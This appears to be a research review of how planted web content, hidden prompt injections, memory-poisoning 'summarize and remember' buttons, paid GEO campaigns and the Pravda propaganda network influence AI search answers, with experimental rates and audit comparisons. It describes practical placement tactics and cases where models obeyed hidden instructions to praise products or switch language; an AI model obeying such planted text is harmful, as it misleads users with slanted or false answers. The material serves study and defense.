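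For commercial agents, Zhang and colleagues could examine only the sources cited in finished reports. UGC accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). In every topic, Gemini cited at least one UGC page repeatedly. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract for 19 questions. OpenAI's low figure is encouraging but doesn't prove safety, since an agent can use a page without citing it. To measure exposure and uptake in these products, the researchers would have had to publish false recommendations where real people could find them, which they considered unethical.

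## Tests that published invented content on the live web

Most experiments on recommendations skip some of the steps between a stranger publishing a page and an assistant using it in an answer. Kong and colleagues gave the assistants the addresses of their pages, and Zhang and colleagues added their text to search results on their own computers. On the live web, a search engine must first discover the page by crawling, and the page must then get through ranking and selection before it can affect the written answer. Companies reveal little about these stages, so outsiders can test them together only by publishing something and checking whether it appears in answers. Some researchers and journalists have done this with inventions they considered harmless, such as a nonexistent keyboard and a hot-dog contest that never took place.

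### Tracing an answer to a planted page

An answer could match a planted page by coincidence, so researchers include unique invented names, phrases or numbers as markers. If no service produced a marker before the page was published and an answer contains it afterwards, the page is almost certainly the source, even if the answer does not cite it.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, turned the check before publication into a number. They asked *N* AI search services about an invented topic. *S*ᵢ is 1 if service *i* replied with at least one specific factual claim about the topic, and 0 if it did not. The topic's "prior knowledge density" is then

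PKD = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ.

The Fudan University researchers required a value below 0.05. With ten services, the value can only be a multiple of 0.1, so the rule requires that no service have any information about the topic. For real topics, they applied the same rule to the markers.

After publication, the researchers counted how many answers cited a planted page and how many contained a marker. Neither count shows whether the answer endorsed the planted claim. Outsiders also see only the finished answer, so if the planted content is missing, they can't tell whether the search failed to find the page or the model ignored it.

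### Posts on sites that AI search already cites

Liu and colleagues first looked for the sites where someone planting text would want to publish it. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten AI search services, six Chinese and four English-language, and collected 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a service's ten most-cited sites.

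The researchers then tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both opening accounts and posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or without visible delay. But some frequently cited sites are hard to post on. Reddit, with 572 citations, requires new users to build a reputation before posting, and its communities are strict about deleting posts.

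#### Three topics on nine sites

In April, the researchers published 27 articles, with one article on each of three topics on every one of nine sites. Two topics were a non-existent engineering method, the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and a non-existent ergonomic keyboard. The third was a real question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, but the articles cited an invented statistic from an invented firm. The researchers asked every service five questions per topic each day for a week.

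Eight of the ten services, all except Qwen and DeepSeek, cited an article about the invented method within seven days. Across all topics, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker.

Liu and colleagues' table shows higher rates because it counts a service's answers on a topic only from the day the service first cited one of the articles. This removes the delay before indexing, but it also leaves out every service that never cited an article on the topic. The last column below estimates the rate for all answers, assuming the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the three topics.

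| Topic | Services citing an article | Cited, from first citation on | Marker, from first citation on | Cited, all answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Real question about programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |

Many answers cited an article without repeating its distinctive claims. Perplexity cited the articles about the invented method in 13 of 35 answers, none of which contained a marker. ByteDance's Doubao reproduced a marker in 23 of 35 answers.

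#### Ten more inventions

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a soy-milk stall, a theme park and a bookstore. For each topic they published one post on each of the three sites that had worked best, then asked all ten services three questions a day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted page and 28.8% contained a marker. Nine topics appeared in answers, with citation rates between 22% and 58%. The tenth, a storage box for scents, never appeared, apparently because the services misread its name.

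These rates are more useful than the rates counted from the first citation because they include every service and every day. All ten topics were new to the web, so they confirm the result for the Cactus Gravity Protocol but do not repeat the test of a real question.

#### Where the post appears

To measure how much the choice of site matters, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a site the services often cited and the other on a site the services rarely or never cited. The frequently cited site produced the first citation or marker in all five pairs.

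The researchers then added posts on the weaker sites. In the best case, the services picked up the content after 20 posts. The worst case was a WordPress site that the researchers ran themselves, where 40 posts got no citation within a week. These numbers are not a conversion rate, because the destination, the claims and the pair of sites all changed between comparisons.

#### A $14 purchase

Some companies sell this kind of placement as GEO. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14, for its cheapest option, to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor published 13 posts on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the markers, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase. The vendor used accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses, a pattern that could help moderators recognise such campaigns.

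The purchase links a payment and a set of posts to an answer from a service that the public uses, and the markers make coincidence very unlikely. This shows that such a purchase can work, but a single case is almost no evidence of how often. With one success in one attempt, an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The purchase also concerned a technique that nobody else had written about, whereas most paying clients presumably have competitors.

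### Data voids

Invented topics work well in these tests because they are data voids, search terms with little or no reliable content. A search engine returns the best match it has, so a page that would rank low on a popular topic can come first. The model then reads that page with no other source to contradict it and no relevant knowledge from its training. A data void therefore makes both the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG* easy to meet.

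Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, point out that an ordinary results page gives the user some warning. Somebody who searches for an obscure supplement and finds only a blog and a forum may become suspicious, but a fluent AI answer hides how little there was to find.

The New York University Abu Dhabi researchers created 56 data voids and published one page for each, using five strategies that Golebiewski and boyd had described in earlier work on search engines. They then asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro three versions of a question about each topic, producing 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success if it cited the page, used its content without a citation, or only listed its link. Of the 156 successes, 144 were citations.

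Each strategy had 10 to 12 topics, and its success rate in this table comes from adding up the results for those topics.

| Strategy | How it creates a void | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Attaches a false detail to an event too recent for full coverage | A reason why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are red | 49% |
| New term | Coins a phrase that nobody else uses | A "Mandate Skew Index" comparing votes with power | 33% |
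| Outdated term | Gives a new meaning to a term that others have stopped writing about | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm | 29% |
| Fragmented concept | Gives a familiar thing an unfamiliar name, which leads to different pages | Plea bargaining as "negotiated guilt resolution" | 27% |
| Loaded question | Gets people to ask about a conspiracy that reliable sources have not addressed | 5G towers that push people to move to the countryside | 19% |

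After adjusting for the other factors, Guerra and colleagues found that only two strategies differed reliably from the average. Breaking news did better and loaded questions did worse, possibly because loaded questions make the models more cautious.

#### Visibility

How easily a search engine could find the page mattered most. High-visibility pages were on a site more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically. Medium-visibility pages were on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand. Low-visibility pages were on new sites that they left for search engines to discover.

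| Visibility | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (20 topics) | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium (21 topics) | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| Low (15 topics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 56 topics | 30% | 33% | 30% | 31% |

The overall rate of 31% therefore depends on how many topics the researchers assigned to each level. Without the low-visibility pages, it was 42.3%. The zeros also suggest why the WordPress site in Liu and colleagues' test was never cited. Search engines may not have indexed or trusted a site with no history, so owning the site need not be a handicap.

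Adding features that are supposed to attract citations, such as statistics and an early summary, had no detectable effect. Only ten topics lacked these features, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is consistent with how these features work, because they help a page compete with other pages, and a page in a data void has few or no competitors.

#### Why users could do little about it

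Guerra and colleagues wrote each question in an excited, a neutral and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to sceptical ones. The differences between tones and between the three assistants were not statistically significant.

A non-significant result can mean that the experiment was too small, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which show how large an effect the data can exclude. The tests ruled out the possibility that any tone or assistant doubled or halved the odds of success compared with the average, but they did not rule out smaller differences. At a success rate of 31%, doubling the odds would raise it to about 47%, and halving them would lower it to about 18%.

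Tone may have had little effect because a sceptical question contains the same rare term as an excited one, so the search probably leads to the same page. Questions that contained more of the planted page's vocabulary raised the success rate from 31% to 39%.

The finding about assistants needs more caution because it relies on a statistical model in which switching assistants has the same effect at every level of visibility. In the table, the effect appears to vary. Gemini used high-visibility pages about twice as often as ChatGPT did, and medium-visibility pages about a third as often. These differences cancel out in the average. A user might well be safer with one assistant than another, but could not know which without knowing where the planter had published.

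Answers that cited or used the planted content warned the reader more often when the question was sceptical (41%) than when it was neutral (16%). Overall, 40 of these 149 answers (26.8%) included a warning. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 answers, passed on or cited the planted content without any sign of doubt.

All the questions contained the planted term or claim. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children would probably never come across a page about a made-up one. The planter first has to get people to search for the name, for instance through a parents' forum or a WhatsApp group, and the experiment did not test that step.

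### Demonstrations by journalists and a medical researcher

In December 2024, the *Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search feature with a fake page of camera reviews. ChatGPT first gave a normal answer from a version with no hidden text, Search Engine Journal reports. When the newspaper added a hidden instruction to be positive, ChatGPT praised the camera despite negative reviews on the same page, according to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. Hidden text without an instruction also changed the answer. Nestaas and colleagues had already manipulated Bing and Perplexity that year, although Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* calls the *Guardian*'s test the first proof on a live AI search tool. The newspaper told ChatGPT which page to visit, so the test did not cover crawling or ranking.

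Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist with the invented hot-dog title, did test those stages. In early 2026 he published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their results in a made-up eating contest, with himself first. ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. The topic was an almost perfect data void, and Google's search trend data showed a flat line for it, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

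Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to replace Germain by publishing an article that ranked her first in a later contest, but the chatbot she tested still named him. He suspects that other blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking to say it was false, had reinforced his page. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that the first invented claim about a subject with little other coverage can be hard to displace, and that a public correction may even strengthen it.

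#### A disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students where chatbots get their information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers no journal has reviewed, in early 2024. The preprints were obviously fake. Their lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", they included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was entirely made up.

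In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a rare but real condition, and Gemini attributed it to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström had mainly wanted to show how web pages enter a model's training data. But the first answers appeared within a few weeks of the invented content, which is little time to train and release a new model, so they more likely came from live search.

Chatbots did better when given symptoms than when asked about the disease by name. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the chatbots first suggested real conditions, such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

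### Whether the results carry over to well-documented facts

All these tests used invented topics, so the planted claims had no competing evidence. A service that repeats a false claim about the Cactus Gravity Protocol has no other account to draw on. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether planted text could get AI search to say that a common vaccine is dangerous.

The limited evidence mostly supports the objection. In Liu and colleagues' test, about 5% of all answers to the real question about programmers cited a planted article, and only about 1% contained a marker. The invented keyboard also did poorly, although no other page mentioned it. This suggests that planted articles compete with other pages that help answer the question, as well as with pages that mention the same name. A service asked which ergonomic keyboard to buy can draw on a great deal of existing writing. But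 the test included only one topic of each kind, and the topics differed in more than the amount of existing coverage.

Guerra and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. They attached one false claim to a heavily covered news story, the Epstein files, and it appeared in one of nine answers, compared with about half for breaking news in general. However, they say they did not test well-documented topics. A fair comparison would vary the amount of reliable content on a single topic, which is difficult on the live web. *PoisonedRAG* did something similar in the laboratory and found that false answers became less common as the share of genuine passages rose.

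Abundant evidence does not always protect an answer. DuckDuckGo announced Trump's death from rabies even though the US president's health is well documented. But the phrase "Vance rabies" may have been a data void, since reliable sources had no reason to write about it before the joke began. A planter who cannot outweigh the reliable pages on a well-documented topic can look for wording those pages do not use, as with fragmented concepts and loaded questions.

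The objection also matters less for many everyday questions. A new product, a local restaurant or a small firm may have only a handful of pages about it, most of them written by people with something to sell. Germain advises against relying on AI answers for these subjects but trusts them on Plato's main ideas, on which many sources agree. Guerra and colleagues cite a study that attributes Kremlin-linked sources in chatbot answers to data voids, so these gaps may matter in politics too. Tests with invented content are therefore good evidence about thinly covered subjects, though only weak evidence about settled facts.

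### The harm that test pages can do

Real people may read the falsehoods that researchers publish to test whether AI search repeats them. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety from their topics. Guerra and colleagues included health and politics but rejected ideas that could hurt someone, such as a made-up medical regimen. Both groups removed the pages they controlled after the tests, and Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten services.

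A page can keep affecting AI answers after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 articles after 11 days, but four days later Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented method. They could not delete the vendor's 13 posts because they did not control the accounts, and could only ask the vendor and the sites to remove them.

The invented disease bixonimania spread furthest. Osmanovic Thunström had consulted doctors and patients to limit the risk, and any careful reader of the preprints would have seen that they were a joke. Yet *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a peer-reviewed study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited the disease. The journal retracted the study 16 months later, over the researchers' objections. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and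 Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to a fictitious disease. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, in which case the experiment changed the chatbot answers it was measuring.

These precautions also help explain why there is so little evidence on contested facts. Falsehoods are safest to publish on subjects nobody is searching for, where they also face the least competition from other pages. To test a false claim about vaccines in live search, researchers would have to publish it where worried parents could find it.

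## Planted text found on the open web and in deployed services

Researchers who only observe text that other people planted don't mislead anyone, but they give up the controls of an experiment. They can find planted text by searching the web, but they need a citation or an internal log to show that an AI system retrieved it. To show that it changed an answer, they need to compare that answer with one produced without the planted text. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they can't remove other people's pages from the web. There is therefore plenty of evidence about what people plant, patchy evidence about what AI systems retrieve, and little evidence about which answers changed as a result.

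### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* counts planted instructions on the public web. The researchers took about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no web page links to.

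They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions by collecting known examples and swapping in synonyms. A single-pass search for all the phrases found 27,860 matches in the archive, and searches of Censys and Shodan added 3,346. Many matches were harmless quotations in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers checked the matches, labelling near-identical ones as a group, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to a model. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

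That total doesn't give a rate for the web as a whole, because 3,312 of the instances came from Censys and Shodan, which the researchers had searched specifically for the phrases. The other 12,075 came from the archive, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. Site operators had written 81% of these, and most of the rest were in material such as job adverts that other people had placed on a site. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts by visitors, where a stranger can most easily plant text.

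The instructions were also repetitive. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the instances. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, was an instruction to return random numbers. The researchers could assign more than one purpose to an instance.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
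| Stop AI systems from reusing data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate someone's reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secret data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away or spoil their output. The 1,521 attempts at reputation manipulation are the closest to content contamination. They include 1,040 promotions of content or products, 502 demands for a positive review and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Another 542 instructed the model to cite the page, and 541 of those used the same template on one site, which declared its pages authoritative and told the model to trust no other source. The number of hosts, 139, is therefore a better guide to how many people were trying this than the 1,521 instances.

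Planted instructions tend to stay in place. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages, and 66% of those copies already contained a planted instruction.

#### How often models followed the instructions

The researchers then picked 100 different instructions at random, each with a page that contained it, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer and found that the model had followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

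| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models that received plain text followed 8.0% of the instructions, the highest rate. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the instructions in that format. The researchers suggest that markup helps a model detect text that is hidden or out of place, while in plain text a hidden instruction looks like part of the article.

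Some of the low rates for HTML source and full server responses occurred because these inputs are long, and many runs failed when they exceeded the model's capacity. Snapshots of the displayed page caused few such failures and still had a low rate, so they are better evidence that structure helps. However, they may also leave out some hidden text.

The rates also depend on whether a model received the planted text at all, not only on whether the text influenced it. More than half of the 15,387 instances were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, so a model given only the page's text never receives them. The sample of 100 probably included some of these, and they could not have worked on any model when the pages were supplied as plain text.

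Commercial models of undisclosed size pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of their runs, and small models did so in 5%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These trials are a weak guide to how often promotional text succeeds. The sample covered every purpose, and the researchers checked whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page. But a model can follow an instruction to praise a product and still summarise the page. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, a slanted description worked on more services than any other instruction, so promotional text may well succeed more often than 1.6% of the time. The trials also used the researchers' own summarising set-up, and do not show that any AI search service had retrieved these pages.

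### What a search for commands misses

Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, gives 12 examples of planted instructions that the security vendor's monitoring had detected. Three aimed to slant an answer or a judgement. A site impersonating a betting platform presented itself as the only trustworthy one, a Costa Rican spa hid a demand for favourable reviews, and a personal website included an instruction for hiring software to rate its owner highly.

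The most elaborate page in the collection was a scam advertisement for military glasses. It contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it, using tricks such as invisible letters and encoded text. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed ad checker.

Visible plain text was the most common delivery method in the vendor's cases, at 38%, whereas 87% of the instances in the crawl study were invisible to a person viewing the page. Attempts to destroy data made up 14% of the vendor's cases, but destructive commands were only about 1% of the crawl study's. Much of the difference in visibility is because the crawl study counted headers, which visitors don't see. The remaining differences are hard to explain because the vendor doesn't give the number of pages behind its percentages.

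In April, Google reported on its scans of several Common Crawl snapshots. It searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. The planted text it found was mostly simple and included pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, and promotional instructions, one of which seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

Google also found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It uses "malicious" for attempts to steal data or destroy files, and puts promotion in a separate category without giving a trend. The increase is therefore not evidence that more people are trying to slant answers. Google also gives no absolute numbers, so it is unclear how many pages the 32% represents.

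Some planted instructions are harmless or even useful. Google found site owners who asked AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. The Palo Alto Networks article begins with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. This note is also a planted instruction, but following it does not make an answer less supported by the evidence.

A more serious limitation is that all three searches looked for instructions. A fake review that invents a hazard at a rival firm contains no command, so it would not have matched any of the 3,963 phrases. In the crawl study, 99% of instances tried to override the model's task, largely because many of the search phrases were standard override wording. The low counts are therefore not evidence that planted claims are rare.

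The crawl researchers call their count a lower bound even for instructions. Their method could miss instructions that are in other languages, worded unusually or placed inside images. It would also miss pages that a server shows only to AI agents, and most pages that require a login.

False claims have no typical wording to search for, so observers have found planted ones by investigating those who plant them, such as marketing agencies and state propagandists.

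### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a firm

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. A web page offers a button that promises an AI summary. When a visitor clicks it, the visitor's assistant opens with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive versions added paragraphs of marketing copy.

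Over 60 days, mostly by examining links in email, the researchers found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software and website plugins generate the buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to add one.

This method does not depend on search or ranking. The text also reaches the model as the user's own message, so training a model to distrust instructions in web pages would not help. It is reasonable for the assistant to obey, since users often ask it to remember things.

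The findings show that companies distributed these requests, but Microsoft does not say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how often a saved note changed a later recommendation. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. In its most alarming example, which is hypothetical, a finance chief commits millions to a supplier that a poisoned assistant recommended.

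### The Chinese trade in recommendations

An exposé on 15 March 2026, World Consumer Rights Day, revealed that agencies in China had published pages with invented reviews and experts so that AI models would repeat them. Beijing Youth Daily's June investigation, *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), recounts the main case. A company entered a non-existent smart wristband into a generative engine optimization (GEO) system, which wrote several promotional articles and posted them online. Some AI services then recommended the wristband.

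The invented product's name worked as a marker, so this case covers all three steps: the text's existence, its retrieval and the changed answer. It closely resembles the $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues and has the same weakness, since it is a single success with an invented product.

Real brands have used the same method. The newspaper reports that a little-known liquor brand ranked itself above famous competitors such as Moutai in articles it published on small websites. Several AI services then included the brand in their top ten. This is weaker evidence than the wristband case, because a real brand also has genuine pages that could have put it on the list.

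Wang Dingtao, who works for a digital industry association in Beijing, described a typical job to the newspaper. The agency chooses which AI services and likely customer questions to target, then gathers material about the brand, writes articles, and places them on selected sites. One agency said it paid for articles on news sites because models give them more weight, and used cheaper blogging accounts for volume and for text that a news site would reject. Many clients are smaller brands that AI services would otherwise rarely mention, or sellers of health products and cosmetics, which have high profit margins.

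The agency then asks the AI services about the product again. If the brand was missing before and appears now, the agency considers the job done. This is a poor test of whether the articles worked, because answers vary from one run to the next and an agency that keeps asking will eventually get one that names its client. A fairer test would ask the same questions many times before and after publication and include a similar brand for which the agency had published nothing.

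The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has since started a campaign against abuses of AI, with "AI data poisoning" among its main targets. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association says that laws on advertising and unfair competition already cover much of the practice. But according to Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, authorities have pursued few cases so far. One difficulty is gathering evidence, because an answer distorted by planted articles today may be back to normal tomorrow.

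The business continued after the exposé. Beijing Youth Daily found that the exposé had made more people aware of the service, and that agencies now advertised it under names such as "source management". One agency promises to improve how accurately AI models understand a brand, which could describe either honest work or fraud.

#### Sources that only seem independent

Lian Yunbo, of the state-affiliated research institute CAICT, warned the newspaper that agencies can publish many AI-written articles making the same claim, and that later models may retrieve, cite and learn from them. The claim then appears to have many independent sources, although they all come from one client.

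AI services cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. This shows that the services retrieve such pages, but not that anyone planted them to influence AI answers. An honest company may also use AI to write its website, and the detector can make mistakes.

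On forums, votes can help filter out planted comments before they reach an answer. The moderators who warned Zhang and colleagues about fake supplement recommendations were dealing with people who simply post them. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied which comments Reddit's own AI search, Reddit Answers, picks from the discussions it finds. They asked it 10,000 questions three times each and collected the full threads behind the answers, which contained 14.7 million comments. The system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and those written in a formal or directive style.

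A new comment with no votes would therefore be unlikely to appear in Reddit Answers. But someone who controls many accounts could vote for their own comment, and advertisers can easily word their copy as firm advice. Goyal and colleagues also found that repeating a question often led to different threads, so one answer without planted text is weak evidence that planted text isn't reaching users.

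### Propaganda written for machines

The most prominent dispute about planted text concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that translate and republish claims from pro-Kremlin sources. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI models rather than attract human readers. Meduza (2025) reports that this strategy became known as "LLM grooming".

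The following month, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, published an audit titled *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). In the audit, ten chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and the researchers concluded that this volume of articles was distorting the chatbots' answers. The audit used 15 false claims and covered about 150 websites, according to *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025).

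Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed that conclusion. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three were about widely debunked claims, and five were about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They put each question to four separate instances of each chatbot in each city and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

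They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its audit's full list of prompts or scoring rules. In their view, the audit used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that identified it as disinformation.

#### Why the rates differ

NewsGuard has repeated its audits since then. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) tested only Anthropic's Claude. The US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a larger test in July 2026, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, and published detailed scoring rules. The methods differ enough that the percentages do not measure the same thing.

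| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues | Marchl and colleagues | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of test | Early 2025 | April 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | Claude only | 6 |
| Material | 15 claims from the Pravda network | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | 10 pro-Kremlin claims | 15 claims from Russia, China and Iran |
| Style of question | Probably as in NewsGuard's later audits | Neutral, with a yes or no answer | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral and leading |
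| Counted as failure | Repeating the claim | Confirming the claim | Repeating the claim | Anything short of a full debunk |
| Failure rate | 33% | 5% | 15% (20% for malicious prompts) | About 25% |

The style of the questions probably affects the results a lot. NewsGuard usually tests each claim with three kinds of prompt. In a neutral prompt, the tester asks whether the claim is true. In a leading prompt, the tester assumes that it is, and in a malicious prompt, the tester writes as someone who wants help spreading it. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has a safety problem, but it can do this without any influence from planted text. Responses to malicious prompts therefore don't belong in a measure of content contamination, and Marchl and colleagues report them separately.

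The choice of chatbots also matters, but it cannot explain the whole gap. In another NewsGuard audit from 2025, failure rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, according to Mezha. Alyukov and colleagues tested neither Pi nor Perplexity, which failed 47% of the time. But ChatGPT, which they did test, also failed 40% of the time in that audit, whereas ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok together confirmed a false claim in only 7 of their 312 answers to Alyukov and colleagues.

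The three questions about widely debunked claims cannot explain the low rate either. Even if all 21 false confirmations had come from the other ten questions, the rate for those ten would have been only 6.6% (21 of 320). The most likely explanations are therefore the style of the questions, the choice of obscure claims and the scoring.

The effect of scoring is especially clear in NPR's test. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened correctly, analysed the claim or its source accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Mixed answers counted as failures, though some would have passed under the yes-or-no scoring that Alyukov and colleagues used.

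#### A citation does not show what changed the answer

Failure rates measure how often chatbots were wrong about claims that the Pravda network had published, not whether the network caused the errors. Of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim in the test by Alyukov and colleagues, only four used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. It may have used such a page without citing it, learned the claim in training, found it elsewhere, or guessed wrong.

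Citations can also mislead by including a source that did not make the false claim. In the Claude audit, the chatbot confirmed a false claim that 450 Ukrainians were dying every month while trying to cross a river into Hungary. It cited a Pravda site that had spread the claim and an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, but that article reported 45 deaths in total, which was accurate at the time.

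Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without confirming the claim, two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The other third presented the Pravda site's account as one among conflicting reports. These answers pass a yes-or-no test of whether they confirm the claim, but they still present a fabricated story as a serious possibility, so the 5% figure may understate the distortion.

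Removing one set of sources does not always solve the problem. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The block on the websites also seems to have been incomplete, since Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues recorded the following month.

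#### Flooding and data voids

All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the narrow questions, and none from the three about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding the web had worked, the sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they find no better source, and that most users will rarely ask questions obscure enough for this to happen.

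Their results support the idea that data voids matter, as do the experiments that filled such gaps with invented pages. But the test partly guaranteed this outcome, because the researchers based five of the questions on claims found only in Pravda stories. A search for those claims could hardly find anything else on the exact subject.

Flooding and data voids can both be part of the explanation. A data void explains why a chatbot has no good source, and flooding can explain why the only available source is a Pravda page. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids even if nobody targets them. Alyukov and colleagues regard the network's indiscriminate copying as evidence that it does not target data voids. They may be right, but the effect on a user who asks about a poorly covered subject is the same either way.

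Later evidence fits this combined explanation. According to NPR, the political scientist Morgan Wack has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A propagandist controls only the supply of questionable sources. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

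Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that news articles exposing Pravda sites may also have raised them in search results, because search engines count links from other pages. This is a hypothesis, but Germain suspected something similar about his invented hot-dog contest.

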